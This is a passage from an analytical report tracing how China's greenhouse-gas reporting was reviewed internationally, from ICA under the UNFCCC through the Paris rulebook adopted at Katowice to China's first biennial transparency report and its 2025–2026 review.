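Governments gave ICA a proper legal footing at the next conference, in Cancún, Mexico, in December 2010, where India brokered much of the language. They agreed that developing countries should file a biennial update report (BUR) with an updated inventory and information on actions, needs and foreign support. ICA would examine these reports under the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, a standing committee of all members, with the aim of increasing "the transparency of mitigation actions and their effects". That aim is narrower than accuracy, because a country can show every step of its calculation and still get a wrong figure if someone misreported the coal data.

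The detailed rules came a year later in Durban, South Africa. The UNFCCC (2011) decision gave developing countries until December 2014 to file a first BUR and required another every two years, with an inventory no more than four years old at filing. The first deadline was flexible, as countries "should" meet it "consistent with their capabilities and the level of support provided for reporting". Developed countries were to pay the full cost of preparing the reports. The preamble describes ICA as "non-intrusive, non-punitive, and respectful of national sovereignty".

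ICA has two steps after a country files its report. The first is a technical analysis. A team of experts from a UN roster spends a week reading the report, sends the country written questions through the secretariat and drafts a summary. The country comments on the draft, and the team finalises it in consultation with the country. The second step is a "facilitative sharing of views", a workshop in which other governments can question the country. The analysis produces a summary report, while the workshop produces only a record of the exchange.

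In 2013, governments adopted rules that set out what the experts could do. The experts check whether the report contains each required element, analyse the information, and agree with the country on what help it needs to report better. They must do this "without engaging in a discussion on the appropriateness of the actions". They may ask how China calculated the emissions saved by its wind farms, but not whether it should have built more of them or whether a 40 to 45% cut in carbon intensity was enough.

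That restriction seems reasonable, and it follows the distinction between verification and political review. A more important limit is that the experts' mandate does not require them to check the reported figures against satellite data, trade statistics or another agency's coal totals. They analyse the country's report and any additional technical information it chooses to provide.

Developed countries went through a parallel process called international assessment and review. Its name used "assessment" and "review", the two words BASIC had kept out of paragraph 5. Before Durban, the UNFCCC (2011) published an Australian draft that called for a "facilitative, robust, rigorous and transparent assessment" of developed countries' reports.

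In one line of the Durban preamble, governments also recognised that the guidelines for international verification of foreign-funded actions "correspond to" those for ICA. At Copenhagen, these actions were supposed to face stronger checks, and China had offered to open its few foreign-funded projects to real international verification. After Durban, those projects got the same mild analysis as the rest.

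### China's two reports

China filed its first BUR on 12 January 2017, more than two years late, and by then its second was also overdue. The dates below come from two UNFCCC expert summaries, *Technical analysis of the first biennial update report of China* (2018) and *Technical analysis of the second biennial update report of China* (2020).

| | First BUR | Second BUR |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 12 January 2017 | 25 June 2019 |
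| Newest inventory year | 2012 | 2014 |
| Emissions that year, before subtracting carbon absorbed by land and forests | 11.9 billion tonnes | 12.3 billion tonnes |
| Experts met in Bonn | 22–26 May 2017 | 2–6 September 2019 |
| Draft went to China | 11 August 2017 | 2 December 2019 |
| China replied | 10 November 2017 | 27 February 2020 |
| Final text | 28 March 2018 | 17 June 2020 |
| Date on the summary | 6 April 2018 | 14 July 2020 |

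(The totals are in carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts the other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.)

China blamed both delays on late foreign funding. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for such reports, provided $900,000 in 2015, and China started work on the first BUR after the money arrived. For the second, China also cited the 2018 reorganisation that moved climate policy to a new Ministry of Ecology and Environment. China could easily have paid the $900,000 itself, but the 1992 treaty requires developed countries to cover this cost. China had built its case at Copenhagen on that treaty, so it had good reason not to start paying.

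China reported old data, and its second BUR exceeded even the lenient limit on age. The first BUR's inventory year had ended four years and twelve days before China filed it, which the experts accepted as within the limit. The second's had ended almost four and a half years before filing. The experts recorded the breach and China's explanation, and nothing followed. Other governments questioned China about the first BUR at a workshop in Katowice, Poland, on 3 December 2018, when the emissions data were nearly six years old.

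### What the experts found

Six experts, from Antigua and Barbuda, New Zealand, Greece, Georgia, Malaysia and South Africa, analysed China's first BUR. They judged it "mostly consistent" with the guidelines and "mostly transparent", and praised China for setting up a permanent inventory system. They also listed many gaps, the most serious of which concerned the inputs to the calculation.

China reported where its fuel data came from but gave only national totals for coal, oil and gas. It told the experts this was because it had so much detailed data. It did not explain the source of its own emission factors, which are used to convert tonnes of Chinese coal into tonnes of carbon dioxide. It also left out carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and other indirect gases, which it was encouraged but not required to include.

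China had calculated its fuel emissions in two ways, from the fuel each sector consumed and from national supply, but did not publish the difference. When the experts asked about it, China replied that the gap was under 5% and too small to report. For its second inventory, China did publish that the gap was below 5%. Fuel burning in that inventory produced 8.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the two methods could differ by as much as 446 million tonnes.

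China's claims about its policies were harder to follow than its inventory. It reported that a nationwide energy conservation programme had saved 1.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2015. It worked this out partly from the fall in energy use per unit of GDP, so the claimed saving depended on the same economic statistics as the intensity target. Many of the estimates converted saved energy into emissions with an average factor from the 2005 inventory, which the experts learned only by asking. The saving from "non-fossil fuels" included savings that China also listed separately under wind and solar power. China told the experts that it had not added the figures up, to avoid counting them twice. (The summary's conclusions give the 1.9 billion tonnes in the wrong unit, a million times too small, and this survived seven months of comments and consultation with Beijing.)

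Under the Copenhagen Accord, China's own verification was the main safeguard for its self-funded actions. The experts' most telling finding was that they could not tell how China verified any individual measure in its table. China explained that its system tracked the combined result of all the measures, and it asked for help in verifying the savings from single ones. Seven years after He Yafei promised a system to monitor and verify the results, China still could not verify them action by action. China said so openly, which counts in favour of the process, since outsiders had no other way to get that answer from the government. China said that by the second report, no international support for this verification had arrived.

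### "Not mandatory"

China improved its second BUR by stating which standard methods it had used for each sector and providing the missing data on land use, both of which the first team had asked for. Eight new experts, led by a Canadian and a Mexican, credited China for these changes and, like the first team, found the report "mostly transparent".

China was firmer when the experts asked for the values of its own emission factors. It replied that reporting them was not mandatory, that staff and money were limited, and that it had not made this a priority. It gave much the same reply about indirect gases, recalculating older inventories and a consistent time series. China was right that the rules required none of the four, so the experts could only write that the information "could facilitate a better understanding" of the report.

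The missing series made some trends impossible to read. China reported in its first BUR that its land and forests had absorbed 576 million tonnes in 2012, and in its second that they had absorbed 1,115 million in 2014. The figure nearly doubled because China changed its method and widened the range of land it counted, and chose not to recalculate 2012.

China did recalculate 2005, because that is the base year of its intensity target. The two expert summaries allow a rough comparison. In the first, carbon dioxide made up 80% of 7,467 million tonnes in 2005:

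7,467 × 0.80 = 5,974 million tonnes

In the second, 10,275 million tonnes in 2014 was 61% more than in 2005:

10,275 ÷ 1.61 = 6,382 million tonnes

China's official carbon dioxide emissions for the base year had therefore risen by about 400 million tonnes, or 7%. If later emissions stay the same, a higher base-year figure makes the cut in intensity look larger. China revised later years too, so the revision may not have made its progress look better, and better energy statistics are a common reason for such revisions. An independent reviewer of the target would still have wanted to know how much the revision affected it. The experts noted the recalculation, reported China's reason and asked again for a consistent series.

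China remained behind schedule. By December 2024 it had filed three BURs, according to the Chinese government's *First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (2024), while the Durban timetable called for five. Governments had promised at Durban to revise the ICA guidelines by 2017. In 2022 they decided to keep the guidelines unchanged and to consider a review by 2028, according to UNFCCC's *Revision of the modalities and guidelines for international consultation and analysis*, although the Paris Agreement's reporting system was already replacing ICA for most purposes.

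### Did ICA check anything that China had refused?

In November and December 2009, China ruled out both remote expert review and open questioning by governments for the actions it paid for itself. It later accepted a version of both under international consultation and analysis (ICA), in which experts from fourteen countries reviewed its reports and government delegates questioned it. Almost all the actions in China's two reports were self-funded. China put the foreign grants and cheap loans it had received since 2010 at about $5.2 billion, and its additional needs at 1.3 trillion yuan a year. These figures are consistent with Yu's prediction that only a very small share of Chinese measures would have foreign support. The experts asked about the self-funded measures, and China answered most of their questions.

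ICA verified very little. Nobody outside China confirmed a coal total, tested an emission factor or established that any listed measure had cut emissions by the amount claimed. The experts could check whether China had explained its figures, and sometimes got it to explain them better, but they could not check whether the figures were true. China also saw and commented on every finding before publication. The result closely matched He Yafei's offer of 17 December 2009, a dialogue that was "not intrusive" and respected sovereignty.

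This may undersell ICA, because regular reporting comes before any serious check. Before Copenhagen there was one Chinese inventory, for 1994. By mid-2019 there were also official figures for 2005, 2010, 2012 and 2014, and a published list of the flaws in China's figures. Chinese officials had built the institutions to produce the figures and had twice answered foreign experts' questions without any of the consequences that Beijing had feared from Kyoto-style review. But these gains came mostly from the clause on reporting every two years, which had drawn far less attention at Copenhagen than the fight over "scrutiny" and "assessment".

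## Why did China accept common rules by 2018, and what did it keep out of them?

ICA covered only developing countries. Rich countries had a stricter process, so the climate treaty still had separate systems for the two groups it had defined in 1992. On 15 December 2018, at Katowice in Poland, China and the other members of the Paris Agreement adopted a single system to replace both. Decision 18/CMA.1, the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support*, sets out this system and forms the transparency part of the Paris rulebook. China had agreed to the outline three years earlier, in talks with the United States, but it resisted a single set of rules until late in the Katowice conference.

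### From Beijing to Paris

On 12 November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28% from the 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and non-fossil fuels to supply about 20% of its energy by 2030. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the two presidents also promised to work for a 2015 agreement "applicable to all Parties".

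The presidents did not mention verification, or any international reporting or review of emissions. The closest they came was to list greenhouse gas data management among the subjects on which officials from the two countries were already working together. But the announcement eased two of the fears behind China's refusal at Copenhagen. China had opposed any peak year for developing countries in 2009, and now it named one for itself, as something it "intends" to achieve. The presidents also added the words "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. This weakened the link between a country's duties and its status in 1992, because national circumstances change while the list in Annex I does not.

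Ten months later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, China and the United States supported an "enhanced transparency system" for the Paris agreement in the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change, Sept. 25, 2015* (2015; full text published by the USC US-China Institute). The system would include "reporting and review of action and support in an appropriate manner", and it "should provide flexibility" to "those developing countries that need it", depending on their capacities.

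China conceded a good deal in that sentence. "Review" was one of the words that BASIC had spent a day and a half keeping out of the Copenhagen Accord. "Those developing countries that need it" is also narrower than "developing countries", because some developing countries have the staff and data to follow the full rules. China also gained, because "support" brought rich countries' climate finance under the same system, and "in an appropriate manner" left open who would review what, and how often. In October, the Congressional Research Service (2015) pointed out that China had not promised the detailed, internationally reviewable reports that richer countries already filed every two years.

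Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted that December, closely follows the presidents' wording. Its first paragraph states the same purpose of building "mutual trust and confidence" and promoting effective implementation. Its second paragraph repeats the sentence on flexibility almost word for word, but strengthens "should" to "shall". The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) called the two countries' joint work a major contributor to the Paris Agreement. The matching texts support that claim on transparency, though governments tend to overrate their own diplomacy.

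Article 13 obliges every country to provide a greenhouse gas inventory and the information needed to track progress towards its nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate target that each country sets for itself. Both go through a technical expert review, and then other governments question the country in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Developed countries must also report the support they give.

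Article 13.3 requires the transparency framework to be implemented in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty". Governments had used nearly the same words at Durban in 2011 to describe ICA. The Copenhagen Accord had set a "rigorous, robust and transparent" standard for checking rich countries. Article 13 gave rich countries such as the United States and Germany the protections that the BASIC countries had demanded for themselves.

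### One rulebook or two

Article 13 left open whether the detailed rules would come in one set or two, and governments argued about it for the next three years. *Informal consultations begin on transparency framework under Paris Agreement*, in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that India wanted to build on existing arrangements. Those arrangements had two tracks, so building on them would have been a way to keep the division. India also wanted the checks on financial support to be as rigorous as those on emissions. The United States spoke for the Umbrella Group, a loose bloc of developed countries outside the European Union, and Switzerland spoke for a smaller mixed group.

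China was on India's side of this argument. *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Katowice* (2018), by the Washington think tank C2ES, describes a push by China and some other developing countries to return to a more divided approach. Common rules were the top objective of the United States, although President Donald Trump had announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement. The same split appeared in the talks on how countries should describe their targets. Third World Resurgence reported that the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes China and India, led the call for different guidance for developed and developing countries, and that developed countries refused.

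Although China and the United States were on opposite sides of the transparency question, Gao Xiang of China and Andrew Rakestraw of the United States ran the talks on it together. They were co-facilitators at the Marrakesh conference in 2016 and still held the job at Katowice (UNFCCC). Co-facilitators chair the meetings and write up the options, but in that role they do not speak for their governments and cannot decide anything. In September 2018, under the guidance of the co-chairs of the wider negotiations, they set out the progress so far in *Revised additional tool under item 5 of the agenda* (Gao and Rakestraw, 2018).

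It would be easy to make too much of this pairing. No published evidence shows that either man changed his government's mind, and drafting power goes only so far when any country can block the result. Still, for two years a Chinese specialist had heard every objection to every clause, so Beijing was unlikely to misjudge what it was accepting. Gao later explained the rules to two audiences. He was one of the ten contributors to the Chinese-language guide by Ding and colleagues, and he also worked on a guide for developing countries, *Understanding the Enhanced Transparency Framework and Its Modalities* by Yu, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues (2020). (This Yu is not the Chinese climate ambassador of 2009.)

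Late in the first week at Katowice, negotiators had still not settled whether developed and developing countries would follow the same rules. A UNFCCC (2018) draft of 6 December offered three structures: one set of rules for everyone with flexibility built in, separate parts for developed and developing countries, or a common section followed by separate tracks wherever the requirements differed. The UNFCCC draft of 7 December still had all three. Only the common set remained in the UNFCCC's final draft of 14 December, which fits C2ES's account that China and its allies gave up their push for separate rules late in the talks.

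The drafts do not identify which government wanted which option, but some of the discarded options would have hurt China badly. A proposal on 6 December would have reserved flexibility for the least developed countries and small island states, excluding China altogether. Another would have let other developing countries use flexibility only for a set number of reports. Both were gone a day later.

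A third change, made after 7 December, removed the draft's requirement that developing countries follow a rule in full if they had the capacity. Reviewers could not have enforced this requirement, but critics could have quoted it against Beijing. The final decision instead requires a country that uses flexibility to estimate when it will improve.

Observers disagreed about which side China was on. During the talks, Down To Earth's *These countries seem to be working towards a weak and non-ambitious Paris rulebook* accused the United States, the European Union and China of jointly defeating India's call for flexibility for all developing countries, and reported that only the poorest countries and small islands would get any. The final text was much more generous. Li Shuo of Greenpeace East Asia told Dialogue Earth that China had been "an enabler of a solid rulebook" and the main broker between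 rich and poor countries. C2ES's account is more critical of China. Li's description could fit the final days and C2ES's the period before them, which is consistent with the drafts.

### What changed for China

Every country except the least developed and the small islands had to file its first biennial transparency report (BTR) by 31 December 2024, and all countries must use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2006 methods. Proposals in the draft of 7 December 2018 would have let developing countries file two years later, or whenever they liked, and keep using methods from 1996, but none of them made it into the final rules.

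China had declined to give ICA's experts four things because they were not mandatory. Decision 18/CMA.1 makes three of them binding. A country "shall" recalculate earlier years when its methods change and "shall" report a consistent time series, though flexibility can shorten the series. It must also provide emission factors and fuel data in the greatest detail possible. Data on indirect gases such as carbon monoxide remain a "should".

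The rules also cover revisions to China's 2005 emissions, the base for its intensity target. A country must now explain any recalculation and its effect on the trend, and update the figures it uses to track its target. At the end of the target period, it must assess whether it has met the target. No provision allows a developing country to skip these duties.

### The sixteen flexibilities

The decision grants flexibility only in named places, and Ding and colleagues counted sixteen. These are the standard rules and the looser versions:

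| Subject | Standard rule | With flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | Every year from 1990 | The reference year of the country's target, and every year from 2020 |
| Latest year | No more than two years before filing | Three years before filing |
| Gases | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any other gas that is in the target, in a carbon-trading activity or in an earlier report |
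| Key categories (the largest sources) | Sources that together make up 95% of the total | 85% |
| Sources too small to estimate | Below 0.05% of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower; all such sources together below 0.1% | Below 0.1% or 1,000,000 tonnes, whichever is lower; together below 0.2% |
| Uncertainty | Numerical estimates for all sources and for the trend | A discussion in words for key categories, if data for numbers are missing |
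| Quality-control plan | Compulsory | Encouraged |
| Quality-control procedures | Compulsory | Encouraged |
| Emissions saved by each policy | Compulsory where possible | Encouraged |
| Projections of future emissions | Compulsory | Encouraged |
| Length of projections | At least 15 years beyond the next year ending in 0 or 5 | To the end of the target period |
| Detail of projections | By sector and by gas | Simpler method or narrower coverage |
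| Review in the country | For the first report and at least two in ten years | Experts may meet elsewhere instead |
| Answers to reviewers' questions | Within two weeks | Within three weeks |
| Comments on the draft review | Within one month | Within three months |
| Written answers to other governments | One month before the session | Two weeks before |

Of these, the flexibility on years is the most valuable to China. Under the standard rules, a country reporting in December 2024 had to publish an inventory for each of the 33 years from 1990 to 2022. China's Paris target uses 2005 as its reference year, so with both time flexibilities the minimum was three years: 2005, 2020 and 2021. An outsider would then see the start and end of the period, but would have to piece together the 14 years between from older reports that used different methods.

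By contrast, the threshold for small sources hardly matters for a country of China's size. With emissions of 12.3 billion tonnes, its total for 2014, the arithmetic is:

12.3 billion × 0.05% = 6.15 million tonnes

The limit of 500,000 tonnes for each source applies because it is lower, and flexibility raises it to a million. Together, the omitted sources could reach 12.3 million tonnes under the standard rule and 24.6 million with flexibility, which is still only 0.2% of the total.

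The key-category threshold affects quality more than coverage. Statisticians rank sources by size and add them up until they reach the threshold. The sources on that list should get the more accurate methods. At 85% the list is shorter, so a country can use rough methods for more of its mid-sized sources. The rule on projections affects what others can learn about China's plans. Under the standard rule, a report filed in 2024 would include projections to 2040. With flexibility, China could stop at 2030, when its target period ended, or publish no projections at all.

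### Who decides that a country needs flexibility?

Under paragraph 6 of the decision's annex, each country decides for itself whether to use flexibility, which "is to be self-determined". A country that uses it has to name the rule concerned, briefly explain what it lacks the capacity to do, and estimate how long it will take to improve. Reviewers may not question its choice to use flexibility, its claim that it could not follow the rule, or its time frame, for which the decision sets no maximum.

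China has never had to prove that it is a developing country. The Paris Agreement refers to developed and developing countries throughout, but it has no list like Annex I and no procedure for moving a country from one group to the other. The old division therefore survives, but each government decides which group it belongs to.

But China now has to explain its exceptions. Before Paris, its status as a developing country excused it from the stricter rules as a whole, and it gave no reasons. Now it has to claim each exception separately and publicly admit to a specific weakness. A government that advertises its technological strength may find it awkward to write that it cannot estimate its emissions in 1995. This pressure is mild and works only if the government cares how its explanation looks.

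### What reviewers may not judge

Technical expert review has five tasks: checking that a report follows the rules, considering how far the country has carried out and achieved its target, considering the support it has given, identifying areas for improvement, and helping developing countries work out what assistance they need. The tasks do not include verifying the underlying figures. Unlike ICA's experts, reviewers can make a "recommendation" where a country has fallen short of a binding rule and an "encouragement" where it has not followed an optional one.

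The decision also bars reviewers from making political judgements. They may not assess whether a country's target is adequate or appropriate, whether it has chosen suitable indicators to track the target, whether its domestic policies are adequate or whether it has given enough support. They may not challenge its use of flexibility. Reviewers can therefore ask how China calculated its carbon intensity, but cannot object that intensity is a poor measure for an economy whose emissions are still growing.

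Reviews come in four formats. In a centralised review, experts meet in one place, usually to examine several countries' reports. In a desk review, they work from home. In a simplified review, the UN secretariat checks an inventory filed between BTRs. In an in-country review, experts visit the country, but only with its consent and on dates it has agreed to. This is the mild form of on-site access, the fourth level in the ranking used here, and Annex I countries had accepted it for years. The standard rules require an in-country review, but a developing country can choose a centralised one instead, so China kept the right to refuse foreign reviewers on its territory.

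China also kept its climate aid out of compulsory review. In the 2015 joint statement it had promised 20 billion yuan to help other developing countries with climate change. Developed countries must report such support and submit it to expert review, but other donors only "should" report it and can choose whether to have it reviewed. Ding and colleagues noted that the rules do not even encourage these donors to accept a review, and concluded that China need not respond actively. They also noted that the rules do not require reviewers to stand aside when their own country is under review, and advised China to keep nominating specialists who know the country well.

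A country can also limit scrutiny by claiming confidentiality. It can merge figures to protect business or military secrets, and it can show information to reviewers on condition that they never publish it. Any monitoring system needs some protection of this kind, but the climate rules let each country decide what is confidential and say only that it "should" give its grounds.

Governments can question each other more extensively than in ICA's workshop. Any government can submit written questions online during the three months before the session, and the secretariat publishes the questions and answers. The country under review can reply that a question is outside the permitted scope. At the session, it gives a presentation and takes further questions. Registered observers can attend, and the recording goes online. If a country has filed no report a year after the deadline, the secretariat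 schedules a session for it anyway. Ding and colleagues warned officials that the rules provide no way to hold the session in private and that China should prepare for an audience that might include campaign groups.

The sessions may be gentler than that sounds. *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), from the German development agency GIZ, summarises the views of about 80 practitioners from 37 countries who discussed the first round of reports in Bangkok in 2025. Among other things, they discussed whether the questioning added any value. Participants suggested that governments should approach it with "positive vibes", since its purpose was sharing and not reviewing, and perhaps limit the number of written questions.

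### A committee without penalties

The Kyoto Protocol had an enforcement branch, while the Paris Agreement has a committee of twelve experts. Under UNFCCC decision 20/CMA.1, the committee may not act as an enforcement or dispute settlement body or impose penalties or sanctions, and it must respect national sovereignty.

The committee can open a case without a country's agreement only if the country has failed to do something required, such as communicate a target, file a mandatory report or take part in the questioning. Even then, the committee may not consider the content of what the country has sent. If a country's reports break the rules in "significant and persistent" ways, the committee needs that country's consent to look into the matter. It can respond with dialogue, help in finding money or expertise, recommendations, a suggested action plan and, for missing documents, a formal finding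 of fact.

So the system is strictest about whether a report exists. The committee would automatically open a case if China filed nothing, but it would need Beijing's agreement to act on a report with a badly wrong coal total.

### Why did China move?

The best explanation is that the Paris Agreement let each government choose its own target. In 2009 Beijing could fear that checks would lead to limits, as they had under Kyoto. Ding and colleagues conclude that countries have no international legal obligation to achieve the targets they set for themselves, so the compliance committee cannot examine or rule on whether they have done so. Their paper is a later analysis of the rules by Chinese government specialists, not a record of why leaders decided as they did. But the rules they describe would have eased the fear that best explains China's refusal at Copenhagen. The order of events also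 fits this explanation. China announced a target of its own in 2014, accepted review in principle in 2015 and accepted detailed rules in 2018.

The other reason China accepted common rules was that they were mild. By 2018 China had already been through ICA once without any penalty, and the new review was closer to ICA than to Kyoto. The rules were still a burden. Ding and colleagues wrote that the rules placed higher demands on developing countries' reporting, and participants at the Bangkok meeting complained of missing historical data, ambiguous rules and late funding. China also resisted the common rules into December, which it would have had less reason to do if it had thought them trivial. It may have been defending the principle of two tracks more than avoiding the workload, but that principle was valuable to Beijing because other obligations, such as paying climate finance, depend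 on it.

Bargaining with the United States explains the terms of the Paris Agreement better than it explains China's decision in 2018. The United States obtained review for all countries, while China obtained targets set at home, flexibility by capacity, and the two presidents' agreement that differentiation should appear "in relevant elements of the agreement in an appropriate manner". By 2018 the presidents had no comparable deal, and C2ES noted that the Katowice talks lacked the high-level leadership that had helped to deliver Paris. The earlier bargain still constrained China. Article 13 gives flexibility to "those" developing countries that need it, so a separate rulebook for all developing countries, whatever their capacity, was hard to reconcile with a treaty China had joined.

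Better domestic data made acceptance possible. Since Copenhagen, China had compiled several inventories, set up a permanent system for them and worked with American officials on emissions data. But it was not ready for the full rules in 2018. Two years later, Ding and colleagues were still advising China to start familiarising itself with the 2006 methods, which the decision makes compulsory, and pointed to stricter requirements on uncertainty and time series. Flexibility in the rules covered some of that gap. Better statistics therefore seem to have allowed the shift rather than caused it. If weak statistics had been the main reason for the refusal in 2009, one would expect China to have waited longer.

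The weakest of the usual explanations is that China wanted to lead. Li's comments support it, and China Daily reported that Xie Zhenhua, China's envoy, praised the final package as comprehensive and balanced. The United States was leaving the Agreement, so China could gain credit for saving it. But China spent much of the negotiation defending separate tracks for developed and developing countries, which fits poorly with wanting to lead others towards common rules. The rules also did not require China to open its own climate aid to review, although a country seeking to lead might have gained from publicising that aid. The ambition to lead may have affected China's behaviour in the final week, when blocking the rulebook would have made it responsible for a very public failure.

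### Did China give way, or did the rules?

China gave way on coverage. In November 2009 it had said that outsiders could not verify actions it paid for itself. Under Decision 18/CMA.1, reviewers consider progress towards the whole target, whoever paid for the actions. This ended China's narrow reading of the Bali sentence, which had been the basis of its case. China also lost the two tracks, and a reference to common but differentiated responsibilities that was still in brackets among the draft's guiding principles on 7 December. The deadline and methods became the same for China as for Germany. C2ES considered the common system perhaps the most significant outcome of the conference, and described the flexibilities as limited.

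The rules moved towards China's position on how strict the checks would be. In 2009 China demanded checks that were "not intrusive" and respected sovereignty, and this now applies to every country. Reviewers cannot judge targets, the committee cannot punish, and a visit needs permission. The United States had pressed for "scrutiny" in 2009 but settled for this system, which checks American reports just as lightly.

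Ding and colleagues describe three stages: strict division, then parallel systems that mirrored each other, then common strengthening. Their account flatters Beijing by omitting that China opposed the last step. It also makes every change sound like a tightening, although the move from Kyoto's enforcement branch to the Paris committee loosened the rules for rich countries.

The two readings are compatible if access and coverage are separate. By 2018 China had accepted remote expert review and open questioning by governments, on the same terms as almost every other country. It had not accepted mandatory on-site access, or any procedure that would let outsiders establish that its figures were wrong and attach consequences to that finding. Governments must review the rules by 2028. Because they decide by consensus, China can block tighter rules, and other countries can block a return to two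 tracks.

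## How has China behaved under the common rules?

China filed its first biennial transparency report (BTR) on 31 December 2024, the last day the rules allowed. Its first report under the older system had arrived more than two years late, so even a last-minute filing was an improvement. Officials had applied for foreign funding in 2020 and begun work in 2022, according to China (2024), and the State Council, China's cabinet, approved the text before it went to the UN. Gao, Ma and colleagues, in *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, count 32 ministries and departments, more than 300 experts and over 100 meetings. (They work at two institutes under the environment ministry, and this Gao is not the Gao Xiang who helped to run the Katowice talks.)

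### What China disclosed

China reported 2021 emissions of 13.0 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, after subtracting the carbon that land and forests absorbed. That was 4.3% more than in 2020. In *China Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress*, Chen (2026) told other governments that China's carbon intensity had fallen by 50.9% since 2005, against a target of more than 65% by 2030.

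China also now explains where its own emission factors come from, after foreign experts complained that its earlier reports did not. It says the factors for coal come mainly from measurements that companies report to the national carbon market, and from surveys and tests of industrial boilers.

The other repair was to the emissions figure for 2005, the base year of the intensity target. China had already revised that figure upwards once, but this time it published old and new figures for each sector, with reasons. The sector figures now add up to 7,644 million tonnes, 6% more than the earlier total of about 7,210 million. Energy accounts for 223 million tonnes of the increase, partly because China now counts the methane that escapes from surface-mined coal after mining. The Paris rules require an explanation of this kind, which is probably part of the reason China gave one.

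China's estimates of what its policies achieved are still hard to follow. Gao and colleagues credit non-fossil energy with saving 1,730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2021, compared with 2005. They then list hydropower, nuclear power and other renewables separately:

960 + 360 + 1,170 = 2,490 million tonnes

Those sources make up all non-fossil energy, yet their combined figures exceed the total by 760 million tonnes. Different baselines might explain the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't say whether they do. China had admitted under ICA that it could not verify the savings from individual measures, and in 2026 it told South Korea that measuring the effects of its policies was still a technical challenge.

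### Three inventories out of 33

The standard rule called for 33 annual inventories. China supplied three, for 2005, 2020 and 2021, which is the minimum that flexibility permits. They show that net emissions rose by 63% between 2005 and 2020, or about 3.3% a year on average. They don't show whether the growth came early or late, which matters a good deal for judging how close China is to its peak.

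Earlier Chinese reports fill some of the gap, with inventories for 2010, 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2018. That leaves nine of the 14 years between 2005 and 2020 with no official inventory. The omission of 2018 from the BTR is odd, because China's third biennial update report, *中华人民共和国气候变化第三次两年更新报告* (2023), had used the newer UN methods as far as possible to prepare for the BTR, which followed a year later.

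The missing years are the largest of several exceptions that China claimed:

| Subject | What China did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2005, 2020 and 2021 only | Basic statistics back to 1990 are too limited |
| Latest year | 2021, three years before filing | Basic statistics arrive too late |
| Gases | Six of seven, omitting nitrogen trifluoride | No basic statistics |
| Uncertainty | No numerical estimate for the trend | No underlying data |
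| Small sources | Left out minor uses of two industrial gases and some wetland emissions | No statistics or literature |
| Quality control | Ran checks without a written plan | None |
| Projections | None | No official model or scenarios |

China did not use all the leeway the rules allowed. It identified its largest sources using the standard 95% threshold, although it could have used 85%.

China also had to estimate when it would improve its reporting, but it gave no dates in the column headed "anticipated time frames". For the missing years, it promised to upgrade its data collection and "determine, as appropriate, whether to report" them. This is hardly an estimate of time, so the rule against questioning a country's time frame may not protect China here.

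### The expert review

Seven experts reviewed the report from 15 to 19 September 2025. They came from Russia, Norway, Japan, El Salvador, Brazil, Cuba and Türkiye, and the Russian and Brazilian experts led the team. China began receiving the team's written questions on 20 August and eventually received more than 80.

China used its right to decline a visit, so the experts met in Bonn. Most countries in the first round did host a visit. Jean, who leads the planning of reviews at the UN climate secretariat, reports in *TER implementation and outlook* (2026) that 40 of the 47 reviews in 2025 took place in the country under review and seven in Bonn. Some of the 40 hosts were developed countries, which have no choice. Still, China declined the mildest form of on-site access when it was the usual arrangement.

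The experts asked why some required information was missing, how China had chosen its methods and data, and why it had entered codes such as "not estimated" instead of numbers. Gao and colleagues concluded that China should explain omissions in future instead of "skipping" them, and include public links to sources. China has since built an online platform that stores every question and answer and lets ministries work on replies together. These are sensible responses, but this account comes entirely from the side under review.

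The experts' report, which would show what they concluded, does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, more than 14 months after the review week. Gao and colleagues described it as under preparation in slides they wrote some time after the review. That is slow compared with other cases. The summary of China's first biennial update report took ten months (UNFCCC records). Ghana's biennial transparency report was reviewed in December 2025, and the UNFCCC published the result the following September (UNFCCC, 2026). Czechia's review took place in March 2026, and its report is also out (UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report*).

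Nobody has publicly explained the delay. China has up to three months to comment on a draft, but Ghana has the same amount of time. The delay does not show that Beijing is holding the report back, since a large country's data take longer to review and Jean complained that experts are not always free to finish a review. Whatever the cause, outsiders do not know whether the reviewers found that China had broken a binding rule. The best independent evidence on the report is the questions that other governments asked about it.

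### Nineteen questions from seven governments

China took its turn at the multilateral consideration of progress in Bonn on 13 June 2026, one of 37 countries to do so that month. Before the session, governments sent the 37 countries 182 written questions, according to UNFCCC's *Procedural summary report on the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress* (2026). China received 19 of them, nearly four times the average. Only seven members sent any (Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom), and all seven sent some to China. China's replies are in UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to – and answers by – China* (2026).

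Japan asked why China could not report emissions for 2022, and which sectors or statistics were holding it back. China answered that it has a vast territory and a huge number of sources, and that data pass through collection, processing, quality checks, peer review and approval by several ministries. It named no sector. The European Union asked much the same thing and received the same answer word for word. China told both that it had issued a work plan for transparency reporting in 2025, which it expected to speed things up.

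South Korea asked about the years since 1990. China said it lacks consistent, high-quality annual data covering all five inventory sectors for the whole period. The problem is worst for land use, because calculating one year's emissions requires data from decades before, which China said are "largely unavailable". China said it would improve the series from 2020 onwards and "explore the possibility" of going back to 1990.

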